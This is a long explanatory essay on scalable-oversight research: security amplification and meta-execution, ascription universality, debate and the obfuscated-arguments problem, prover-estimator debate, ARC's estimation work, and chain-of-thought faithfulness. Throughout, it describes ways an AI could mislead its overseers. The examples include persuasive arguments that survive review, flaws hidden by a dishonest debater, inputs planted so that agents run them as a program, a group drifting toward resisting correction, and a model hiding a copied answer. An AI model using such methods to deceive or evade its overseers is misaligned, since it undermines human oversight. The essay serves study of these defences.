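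In meta-execution, what an agent reads depends partly on the original input and partly on how other agents have processed it. Those agents try not to pass on anything that a copy of themselves might handle badly. An attacker controls only the original input, so he must find one that is still harmful after the agents have processed it. Christiano applied this idea to three kinds of attack.

### A phrase that causes failure

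In the first, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can add the phrase to a list of forbidden words. Christiano wants a defence that works without anyone discovering the phrase, because the attacker may be cleverer than the designers.

To defeat a single agent, the attacker only has to send it those three words. In meta-execution, the top agent receives a pointer to the message. Helpers who each see one word can build a description of the message's meaning, in which someone lacks the property [z], and [z] is the property of currently doing [w]. Other agents can reason about this description without reading the three words together.

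The agents might still write the dangerous phrase themselves. An attacker could describe a man who has put away the cards for his one-player game, and ask what he is not doing now. To guard against this, agents can vary their wording at random. If an agent chooses equally between "solitaire", "patience" and "a card game for one", and between "not playing" and "no longer playing", the dangerous phrase will appear one time in six. The agents can also repeat the whole computation and take a majority vote. With eleven independent runs, the chance that a majority fail is about 0.5 per cent.

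The attacker now needs a situation that leads the agents to the phrase most of the time, even though they try to be unpredictable. Christiano thinks this is probably quite a bit harder. He would give up on an agent that failed on a phrase as common as "one more", since it was never secure enough. Random wording also helps less if "patience" makes an agent think of "solitaire", and it doesn't help at all when the danger is in a message's meaning.

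### An argument that persuades without good reason

In Christiano's second case, the agent judges arguments about what to do. Arguments made by people generally make its beliefs more accurate, but a more powerful intelligence might find arguments that could convince it of almost anything, true or false. Handling the words more carefully doesn't protect the agent, because somebody eventually has to evaluate the argument.

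Christiano suggests evaluating an argument through questions such as "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" Opening all three pointers and consulting its intuition would expose the agent to the argument again, so it needs a more abstract procedure that requires looking at less. He believes people can find procedures that are at least slightly more abstract and that they would trust more than a direct appeal to intuition, but he thinks this should be settled by experiment.

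He then explains why such a procedure might be more secure. Suppose you learn that you will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly knowing where it came from, and end up believing X. You might as well believe X now. Conversely, if you fully understood how an argument would persuade you and didn't think it should, your evaluation must be at fault. An overseer can therefore check herself by reviewing an abstract record of how she was persuaded, much as a worker uses reflection to examine a trace.

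For example, an AI system might try to get a hospital to adopt a new drug by sending the overseer a moving ten-page account of a girl who took it and recovered. The story convinces the overseer. The record of her reasoning contains one line: "I concluded that [the drug works] because [one patient] took it and recovered." When she reads that line without the story in front of her, she can see that one recovery was not enough to show that the drug works.

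If the record still looks convincing, Christiano thinks one of two things could be wrong. One of the steps may be faulty. For example, the overseer may have relied on a finding that twelve trials had shown a benefit, when the agent that reported it had been misled by a chart. Another round of amplification can divide that step into smaller ones and examine them, just as agents can divide a sentence into words. Or the reviewer may have misjudged whether the steps together should have convinced her.

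This second possibility could lead to a fixed point, which in mathematics is something that an operation leaves unchanged. Here the operation is review. An attacker might find an argument that convinces the overseer and still convinces her when she reviews how she evaluated it. A review of that review would also find nothing wrong, and so on at every level. More rounds of amplification would then no longer help, because an attacker would need to find only this one argument to defeat the group.

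Christiano is unsure whether such an argument would be an attack. If the overseer still thinks at every level that she was right to be convinced, this strongly suggests that she was convinced for reasons she endorses. He accepts that a plainly wrong argument might have this property, but finds it very hard to think of a plausible example.

A common mistake about probability can survive repeated review. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the test picks out the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a patient with a positive result has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. The AI system argues that the chance is 95 per cent, because the test is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. An overseer who doesn't know about this mistake will be convinced. When she reads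 the record of her reasoning, she will approve it for the same reason, and she will approve the record of that review too.

The mistake survives because the overseer uses the same bad rule in every review. She would drop the rule as soon as somebody showed her the numbers for 1,000 people. Christiano's doubt therefore depends on what it means to endorse a reason. If it means accepting the reason after learning everything relevant, an argument can pass every review without showing that she would endorse it. If it means accepting the reason based on what she knows now, wrong arguments that pass every review are not so hard to find.

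Christiano could reply that this is an ordinary gap in knowledge, and that a more capable group would learn the correct rule. He would probably be right about this mistake, since textbooks explain it. But an attacker can exploit an ordinary gap too, and security amplification is supposed to work before anyone has found the weakness.

A review can also miss what an argument left out. Most of the false claims that Ought examined got past its judges this way. If the drug's maker had run forty trials and mentioned only the twelve that went well, every step in the overseer's record might be correct, but the other twenty-eight trials would be missing at every level of review. Christiano's condition that the overseer knows where the argument came from matters here, because she would have to consider how a source that wants to sell the drug had chosen its evidence, and ask for the rest.

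He thought a fixed point was much less likely than the possibility that people can't evaluate arguments in this abstract way and have to read them directly.

### An intuition that cannot be broken down

Christiano's third case concerns questions that a person can answer in perhaps twenty seconds without being able to say where the answer came from. Most of these answers may be right, but a few could be extremely unreliable. In his example, a person considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics, and answers irrationally. An attacker could set up a problem so that the decision depends on such a reaction.

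The group can't look inside the intuition, but it can check when to rely on it. Agents can ask many versions of the question, with details varied at random. If 90 out of 100 copies object when the question mentions torture, but only 5 object when it mentions an equally painful illness, the reaction probably depends on the word "torture". Agents can also study a description of the question for signs that intuition is unreliable there, and compare the answers with answers to similar questions.

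Finally, the group can treat the reaction as one piece of evidence. If a thought experiment makes people feel that some action is extraordinarily important, that is a reason to take the action seriously, but the group doesn't have to act on the feeling.

If an intuition passes all these checks, Christiano again doubts there are clear grounds for calling it a vulnerability. The weakness of this reply is that copies of the same agent share its biases, so a prejudice that appears in all 100 versions of a question will look just like a sound moral judgement. METR's reviewing agents shared a bias in the same way.

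### Counting the information in a question

Christiano later tried to state the general hope more precisely. Suppose questions have a measurable complexity, and the simplest attack that works on an individual agent has complexity kᴬ. Suppose agents can break any question above some lower complexity, k⁰, into strictly simpler ones. They can then keep dividing questions until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group would be more complex than the simplest attack on one member, and a group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

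To define complexity, he imagines someone who picks a question at random by any method that isn't actively evil. She might type random characters or think of an event in her life. If µ(Q) is the probability that she picks question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, this complexity is measured in bits. A question that she picks one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit halves the probability.

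Half of the time, she uses a particular method. She picks a random question, imagines someone answering it, and takes one of the sub-questions that come up. If every question has N sub-questions, the probability of picking a sub-question Q′ is at least

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the parent questions that could lead to Q′. In Christiano's example, "when did [a] happen?" could come from a question about whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression, or from one about whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

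The sub-question is simpler than its parent if she is more likely to pick it. The formula guarantees this when the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability, so the sub-question must not reveal its parent. With 16 sub-questions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each one has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. The table applies the formula to equally likely parents.

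| Possible parents | Minimum probability of the sub-question, relative to one parent | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | One quarter | None |
| 32 | The same | No more complex than the parent |
| 128 | 4 times | At least 2 bits simpler |
| 1,024 | 32 times | At least 5 bits simpler |

This matches the requirement that each round should multiply an attacker's work. If every sub-question is at least two bits simpler than its parent, the simplest attack on the group must have at least two more bits than the simplest attack on one member. Someone picking questions at random would need four times as many attempts to find it. An attacker who had studied the overseer might need far fewer.

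Discarding information also has a drawback, because the worker may have needed it. The same loss leaves the group unable to translate French.

The argument also requires that the simplest questions are safe. Christiano estimated that a person writing one every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people could produce 2 million. They could also generate several variants at a time, and deliberately looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as chance would. He concluded that a team could test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on that number and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

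One hundred million questions correspond to about 27 bits, the size of Saunders's table of two-word phrases. So people could thoroughly test only very small questions, and the group would have to build all of its reasoning from them.

Christiano invited others to improve on the definition, writing that there was "no way that this is the right definition to use." He suspected that a better analysis would need the network of questions and sub-questions to be a small-set expander, meaning that any small set of questions has many links to questions outside the set. A few sub-questions could not then all point back to the same few parents. The five-bit figure therefore illustrates the kind of condition a proof would need, but designers could not rely on it as a threshold.

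### Harmless steps that add up to harm

All of this assumes that a group behaves well if each of its members does, which Christiano called an important open question. The assumption could fail as in the earlier example of the user's values, where the group may start to resist correction after a series of innocent questions. He also worried that ideas and habits would spread through the group, and that the ones that spread best might come to serve goals no member had chosen. He thought that amplifying the security and reliability of whole groups would probably solve this second problem, but he found it confusing and said the tools for analysing it were missing.

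An entrant in Christiano's contest for criticisms of his scheme described a more specific danger. Since meta-execution can run any algorithm, an attacker might write an input that the agents treat as a program. Each agent would carry out one harmless step, like the workers who replaced a 1 with a 0 and passed the job to the left, but the steps together would produce whatever output the attacker wanted. The entrant compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker chains together fragments of code that the target program already contains instead of adding his own.

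The critic credited William Saunders with the further point that limiting what each agent sees may make it harder for the system to detect such inputs. The system as a whole might then be less secure, even though each agent would be more secure.

A group that can run any program won't necessarily run one just because a message tells it to. A sensible agent that read the whole message might recognise the instructions and refuse. But the counting argument favours sub-questions that don't reveal where they came from, and an agent that receives one of these has little chance of recognising the instructions. Reflection could partly make up for this, because workers with a pointer to the trace could look for long runs of mechanical steps that nobody had a reason to request, though they would need to do this before the system acted on the result.

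### Christiano's later note and the decline of interest

Christiano suggested that researchers test two things with people. The first was whether people can judge arguments abstractly at least as well as they can directly. The second was whether a group can make decisions without any member encountering some chosen idea, even when an opponent writes the inputs. His own experiments with meta-execution in *dwimmer* had made him significantly more optimistic. But he warned that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made a system more secure, because a group might handle every attack the testers thought of and still fail against a cleverer one.

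At the time, he thought the biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all. In a note he later added to his proposal, he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but wrote that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why. The phrase "on its own" suggests that he thought the method needed something more, but he didn't say what. Any of the objections above, or the group's loss of skills, could have changed his mind.

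An AI alignment forum republished his posts on both ideas in February 2019. At least three years later, a reader there asked why people rarely discussed them any more, having found only one passing reference in the previous three years. The reader wondered whether researchers no longer thought the problem important, had run out of new ideas, or were too few to work on every approach. Another commenter, speaking only personally, said the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, which "wouldn't necessarily behave well".

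## Whether a system can know everything its own computation knows

An amplified system can mislead its users even if every agent in it means well, because its answer may leave out something found in part of its computation. Suppose a city asks such a system for the cheapest route for a new water main. One branch compares costs. Another checks water pressure and finds that the cheapest route will probably leave one district dry every summer. The top worker asked only about cost, so she recommends that route. The warning is in the trace, but it reaches the city only if somebody looks for it and recognises it.

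According to *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), a key step for alignment is getting models to honestly tell people everything they know. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also report those consequences. A supervisor who knew as much as the model could foresee any harm and train the model not to propose harmful plans. Without this knowledge, the supervisor is likely to reward whatever answer sounds plausible.

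Christiano had already tried to define this kind of knowledge in *Towards formalizing universality*. He called the property ascription universality, choosing an awkward name partly to show that the definition was preliminary. Ascription universality is more demanding than computational universality, which a group can have without understanding the programs it runs.

### What a computation believes

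The definition compares a question-answering system, A, with some other computation, C. A's beliefs are the answers it gives when people ask it questions. If they ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and A answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", that is its belief. This method would miss the beliefs of someone who spoke only Spanish or who was lying. Christiano accepts this limitation because an overseer can use only what A reports.

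The computation C might not answer questions, so an observer has to infer its beliefs. If C plays chess, the observer can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it must believe for its moves to make sense. The observer can also check how C's output depends on the facts. If C returns 1 for the number 113,327, and would have returned 0 if that number had not been prime, then in some sense C knows that the number is prime. Both methods also work on part of C, such as the branch that checked the water pressure.

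Different methods can ascribe different beliefs to the same computation. A chess program can be interpreted as trying to win or as trying to play like a person, and each interpretation implies different beliefs. Christiano requires A to be better informed than C under every reasonable method, rather than choosing one.

He admits that "reasonable" is the vaguest part of the definition. His guideline is that the method must not do the hard work itself. Otherwise, somebody could factor a large number and then claim that every program that stores the number knows its factors.

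### When one set of beliefs is better informed

No system could meet a requirement that A estimate every quantity more accurately than C, because good information sometimes moves an estimate the wrong way. A doctor who hears a patient cough is right to think pneumonia more likely, even if the patient turns out not to have it. In that case, someone who had not heard the cough would have made the better estimate by luck.

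Christiano therefore judges the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third party, such as the engineers who built A. From their viewpoint, A's beliefs dominate C's if

𝔼[X|Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X]|Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The vertical bar means "given that".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | Any quantity with an upper and a lower limit, such as a number that is 1 if the district runs dry and 0 if it doesn't |
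| 𝔼 | The engineers' expectation, which is their best estimate of whatever is in the brackets |
| 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² | The expectations of A and of C |
| 𝔼¹[X] | A's estimate of X |
| Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) | A fact about the two sets of estimates, such as "A's estimate of X is about 0.2 and C's is about 0.9" |

The left side is the engineers' estimate of X after they learn this fact about A and C. The right side is what they then expect A's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, the engineers trust A whatever they learn about C. A "nice" property is roughly one that is simple to define and doesn't depend on infinitely precise estimates. Christiano needs some condition like this to avoid paradoxes when X is about what A or C will estimate.

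With the estimates from the table, the equation can hold or fail as follows:

Dominance holds: 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≈ 0.2 and 𝔼²[X] ≈ 0.9] ≈ 0.2

Dominance fails: 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≈ 0.2 and 𝔼²[X] ≈ 0.9] ≈ 0.6

In the second line, the engineers move towards C's estimate because they think C knows something that A doesn't, which is true if C is the branch that checked the pressure.

Dominance gives the engineers reason to think A is better informed, but doesn't guarantee that it is. Christiano considers this enough for his purpose. If C proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor that would work, the engineers expect A to know about it. C might still fool A by luck, but the engineers have no reason to expect that.

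The definition also requires A to know everything the engineers know. A commenter pointed out that if X is a random number one of them has just thought of, A cannot estimate it and the equation fails. The requirement also causes a problem for the weakened overseer described earlier, who sees too little at once to use her French. A group of such overseers cannot be universal from the viewpoint of someone who speaks French, so Christiano would have to judge the group from a weakened viewpoint too, and then explain why passing that test is good enough. He suggested that people should be fairly reassured if an AI system would look safe to someone who knew little chemistry. But he thought the problem came from a deficient definition, and hoped for a better one.

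### Budgets and transcripts

No fixed system could dominate every computation, because some computations are far more sophisticated than others. Christiano therefore lets A's resources depend on C and writes the result as A[C]. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C.

One of Christiano's targets is for HCH with some advice and a budget of kn to dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. The advice is text that a perfect optimiser chooses because HCH rates it most informative. If k were 3, a tree with 3,000 calls would have to be better informed than any tree with 1,000, and the same ratio would have to hold for a million calls. The larger computation would then need an inspector too. Christiano hoped that, in his idealised proposals, A[A[C]] would be only a little larger than A[C].

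Another writer later described a version without a separate C, in which a system is ascription universal if, relative to what people currently know, its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. Christiano replied that this differed a little from his own definition but was probably a better approach in the long run. Geoffrey Irving, who was working on similar questions at OpenAI, called a similar property "belief closure". The system that planned the water main would lack it if nobody could learn about the dry district by asking the system.

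In Christiano's idealised proposals, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. His practical proposals also give A the computation itself as a hint. For example, the agents in an amplified system could inspect a transcript of C. If C trains a neural network, developers could train the agents alongside it, let them consult individual training examples, or give them interpretability tools. Christiano did not think any of these proposals would be universal without an additional mechanism.

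### Following the steps of a deduction

To see what inspection would have to achieve, Christiano considered computations that search for a program that predicts the answers to past questions, then apply it to new ones. People have reason to trust such a program because it has predicted correctly before, so A can't ignore what the program seems to know.

In his easiest case, the program reasons from explicit statements, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." A group that can see the past questions can test these statements. Suppose the rule about Bob correctly identified whether he was lying in 18 of 20 hands. A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time is about 1,570 times as likely to produce that record as a coin toss. If the group initially gave the rule a 1 per cent chance of being that accurate, and the only alternative was guesswork,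 it should now give it about a 94 per cent chance.

The group can then follow the program's deductions and reach the same conclusions about Bob's next hand. Here the trace contains the beliefs in a form people can read.

### Seeing the numbers without knowing what they mean

Christiano worried more about a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a square matrix of probabilities. Row i and column i stand for the same claim. The entry where row i meets column j is the probability that claims i and j are both true, so each diagonal entry is the probability of a single claim.

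The program imposes constraints that real probabilities would satisfy. For example, if the context shows that i is true, the probability of i and j together must equal the probability of j. Among the matrices that satisfy the constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. It then reports only the entry at the top left. A small matrix might look like this:

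| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Row 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Suppose row 0 stands for a rise in the market and row 1 for a cut in interest rates. The program forecasts a market rise with a probability of 60 per cent. The matrix also implies that if rates are cut, the probability of a market rise is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 per cent. Someone who reads the trace can check every calculation but can't learn how a rate cut changes the forecast unless they know what row 1 stands for. There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten known events to ten rows, and the reader may not have a list of the events.

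Christiano hopes a group could find the right match by looking for the simplest explanation of the program's success. The right match would explain both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts are accurate, while a wrong one would need a separate explanation for each. He also hopes finding the match would not be much harder than finding the program, but he calls this discussion "pretty speculative".

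METR's researchers had an easier version of this problem with the word "PHASEONE", because they could read the agents' reasoning in English.

### A table that somebody else filled in

A lookup table like the one Saunders described has a prepared response for every input, so its trace contains only the input, the matching entry and the output. The person who filled in the table may have thought hard about each entry, and may even have planned to deceive its users, but none of this appears in the trace.

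Christiano replied to this case that the table alone is easy to dominate, but that the computation that matters is the process that produced it, which may be hard to dominate. He treats selection the same way. If developers search through many programs, they may find one that happens to fool A, so A should dominate the whole search and not just the program it finds.

The same problem arises inside an amplified system that saves its answers. If a cache keeps each answer but discards the workspaces that led to it, a later worker who reflects on the tree will find the answer but not the reasons for it. A distilled model's behaviour is even harder to explain, because the reasons for it lie in the training process.

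Christiano is more optimistic about cases where one process deliberately designs another. People might trust a new method with little testing because they trust whoever designed it and the designer had good reasons. If A knows everything the designer knows, it also knows those reasons and can use them to understand the new method. But this requires access to the designer's reasoning, which a trace of the finished method doesn't contain.

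### Whether beliefs are there to be found

A commenter objected that nobody can infer a computation's beliefs from its output alone, so an observer who tries is assigning beliefs to it, not discovering them. He had argued elsewhere that people can't infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational it is, even if they prefer simple explanations. He thought beliefs had the same problem. A chess program that loses its queen might be trying to win and think the sacrifice is sound, or trying to lose and understand the position perfectly.

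Asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about addition, Christiano said he was not assuming there was any fact about what a system believes. A has to dominate the beliefs that come from every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to C, so nobody needs to know which method is correct. An observer could even decide that the adding program has beliefs about what would please God, but this would not make A's task harder, because an arbitrary belief contains no information. C is hard to dominate only when the computation it performs makes its beliefs accurate.

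The reply answers the objection that an observer must choose one interpretation, but it still has to exclude methods that compute the answer themselves, such as one that factors a number the program merely stores. Deciding which methods are "reasonable" therefore still depends on the prior assumptions. In the matrix example, somebody has to decide how much an observer may help work out what the rows stand for before the knowledge counts as the observer's instead of the program's.

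### A flaw that nobody can find

Christiano thought debate might also be universal. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and divide their arguments into smaller claims until a human judge can check one. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. They changed the rules to stop debaters from being evasive, using ambiguous words or asking the same question repeatedly.

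One problem remained, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that the two claims are equally likely to be false. To say which one is false, the honest debater would have to know where a factor lies. The dishonest debater can keep dividing each claim in the same way.

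They also give a general recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to prove a false statement, F. He picks a statement P that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and argues for both P and "P implies F" (P ⇒ F). He then supports P with another uncertain statement, Q, and supports P ⇒ F with a third, R. This gives four steps, only one of which is false.

| If these statements are | The false step is |
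|---|---|
| P false, Q true | Q ⇒ P |
| P false, Q false | (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P |
| P true, R true | R ⇒ (P ⇒ F) |
| P true, R false | (R ⇒ (P ⇒ F)) ⇒ (P ⇒ F) |

Each step is equally likely to be the false one. After twenty rounds, the argument has about a million steps and still only one mistake. Even a judge who evaluates steps perfectly would have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding the mistake by checking a thousand steps at random.

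The judge can't reject every long argument that depends on all its steps, because some honest arguments are like that too. In one pair of honest physics arguments, each tree had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a claim to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example would be a problem in practice, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. In the physics debates, they had no similar way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

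The equivalent for amplification is a tree that contains questions the model can't answer. Telling such a tree from a good one sometimes requires unpacking all of it. Reflection gives workers a pointer to the tree but doesn't remove this difficulty. Readers in the earlier experiments missed mistakes they could have seen, whereas here a reader may correctly judge every step she opens and still not find the mistake.

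Ascription universality also faces this difficulty. An expert may know an answer from experience, through concepts she can't explain to a layperson in a reasonable time. She can write out a longer argument in ordinary terms, but her expertise may not help her find a mistake in it. Earlier theory showed that debate could settle questions whose full arguments were exponentially long, but it assumed debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify.

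### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this limit and reduce the amount of checking needed. One debater writes a complete transcript of the computation, with every step in a form a person could check. The other names a step it claims is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier parts of the transcript it depends on.

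For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The honest debater can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. An obfuscated argument fails because the transcript is short enough for the other debater to check in full.

The protocol can also handle questions on which people disagree. Suppose a debater reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn leaves one out, predicting that 75 per cent of people would say its method was flawed. If the other debater challenges this, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether close to 75 per cent agree.

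This version requires that small errors in such figures have little effect on the final answer. An average meets this condition. But if the question is whether an odd number of people said yes, a mistake about one person reverses the answer. The condition includes a limit, K, on how much the computation can magnify an error, and the number of judgements grows with K². When K is 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million judgements for one challenge. The proof was meant to show that the number of judgements stays constant as the computation grows, so a practical version might need far fewer.

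The protocol also assumes that debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that the computation has a human-readable transcript short enough to write. These assumptions leave out much of what makes universality difficult. The program with the matrix can write out all of its arithmetic, but that won't explain why its forecasts are worth trusting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether another protocol could handle computations that lack such a transcript without giving the dishonest side an advantage.

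### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that doesn't require a full transcript. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the claim she picked until a person can judge the final claim directly.

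In each round, the judge compares Bob's estimate for the current claim with his new estimates for the claims that support it. Alice gains if the estimates are inconsistent in the direction she named and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement.

Bob can therefore win without finding the flaw. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, and both know that one is false but not which one. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can only guess, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate will be off by 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error will be about 0.01, so she will have gained very little from hiding it.

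For Alice to win when she is honest, her argument must be stable, meaning that if each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Here ρ measures how much the argument magnifies errors. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. With 300 studies, 200 would support the drug, and 50 of those would have to be wrong before it lost its majority. If an opponent makes 50 of the 200 wrong, chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10, because any single error ruins it.

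The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds of ten claims each, this is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, compared with about 100,000 if Bob has to pick claims at random. But the bound on the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims in each round, and for ten claims this factor is about a billion. An argument that draws on many pieces of evidence at once is more likely to be stable, but Bob needs much more computation to handle it.

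The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a limit on usefulness rather than safety. They also assume that an honest Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly. Their result holds on average across questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in each debate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the work on an AI alignment forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but she replied that the protocol did not solve the examples from her 2020 post. A judge can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she wanted a way to accept the honest ones. One possibility would be a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where any flaw would be. She added that even this would miss anything that models know but can't support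 with an argument that people understand.

In the same discussion, Irving acknowledged that Bob must know what Alice knows, a condition the paper had not stated plainly. He thought this would hold if the two were similar models and Bob could read Alice's thoughts or see the same context, but not if Alice were a much stronger model. Bob therefore needs something like the access that reflection provides before the protocol can begin.

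### Corrections and early tests

In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version after three new co-authors found an error in the main theorem. The original defined stability using the probability of each claim given the claims before it. The new definition uses the probability of each claim by itself and allows the errors to occur together in any pattern.

This matters when pieces of evidence share a source. Suppose three studies support a conclusion, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If the errors always come in pairs, a majority can be wrong 15 per cent of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post that its author says no specialist has checked, makes a related criticism of the first version, which showed how to build stable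 arguments from independent evidence but gave the judge no way to confirm that the evidence was independent. The corrected definition covers the worst case, but it counts fewer arguments as highly stable.

Practical evidence is less encouraging. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that they settled into poor strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others ended up in debates that conveyed no useful information. The theorem shows that honesty is the best strategy for Alice when Bob responds well, but ordinary training may not lead the agents to that strategy. The original paper anticipates part of this problem and recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Guan and Hou's results don't refute the theorem, but they show that developers can't rely on it without testing what their agents learn.

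### Explanations for an algorithm to read

Debate and amplification are both meant to turn what a computation knows into an argument that a person can follow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to do without the human reader. According to *Returning to ARC*, it aims to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and use them to detect and correct misalignment. An algorithm would read these explanations, so they could be as large and as hard for people to understand as the networks themselves.

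*Research update* gives an example of how such an algorithm might use part of a computation. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without calculating any roots, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, for a total of 90. If someone supplies the calculation for √110, whose sixth decimal digit is 8, the estimate should rise to 93.5. Each further calculation improves the estimate, and all twenty together give the exact sum.

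ARC compares these methods with random sampling, which estimates how a network behaves by running it on many inputs. Sampling is poor at detecting rare events. If a network does something harmful on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, describes the conjecture behind ARC's current research. The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that if sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well.

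So far, ARC has mainly studied simple cases, including small networks with random weights. It reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems involving random products, and says its theoretical progress in 2025 was unusually fast. ARC also explained a small model that picks the largest of several numbers. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports that the explanation gave estimates much closer to the model's true accuracy than formal proofs did, but without the proofs' guarantee of a minimum accuracy.

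ARC also admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". If the conjecture is correct, an algorithm might estimate how often the program with the matrix would make a disastrous forecast, even if nobody knew what the rows meant. That could be enough to stop people from using the program, but they still wouldn't know what it had learned about interest rates, which is the kind of knowledge ascription universality requires a system to report.

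## Reading a language model's chain of thought

ARC hopes that algorithms will read explanations too large for people to follow. The chain of thought that a language model writes before it answers is much easier to read, and developers already have it. Its value depends on its faithfulness and its monitorability. Faithfulness is how accurately the text describes what determined the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the text to predict properties of the model's behaviour. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being faithful. If a model copies a leaked answer and writes that the number came to it in a dream, its account is false, but any reader can see that it didn't solve the problem.

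### Sub-questions in separate contexts

By 2023 researchers had found that a chain of thought can mislead in two ways. The model's answer may not depend on the reasoning, so it stays the same when someone cuts the text short or adds a mistake. The answer may also be swayed by something the reasoning never mentions, such as a user's guess. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting questions into subquestions would reduce both problems.

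One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons about this in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, which is recursive delegation with a single layer of helpers, the model first writes two sub-questions about when each band formed. Separate calls to the model, each given only its own sub-question, answer 1996 and 2004. If a later sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer and asks the question in another round. A final call receives the original question with the list of sub-questions and answers, and chooses yes or no.

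They also tried an intermediate method, in which the model wrote sub-questions and answers in one continuous text. This helped show whether an improvement came from the format or from the isolation. The table gives averages over 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
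| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

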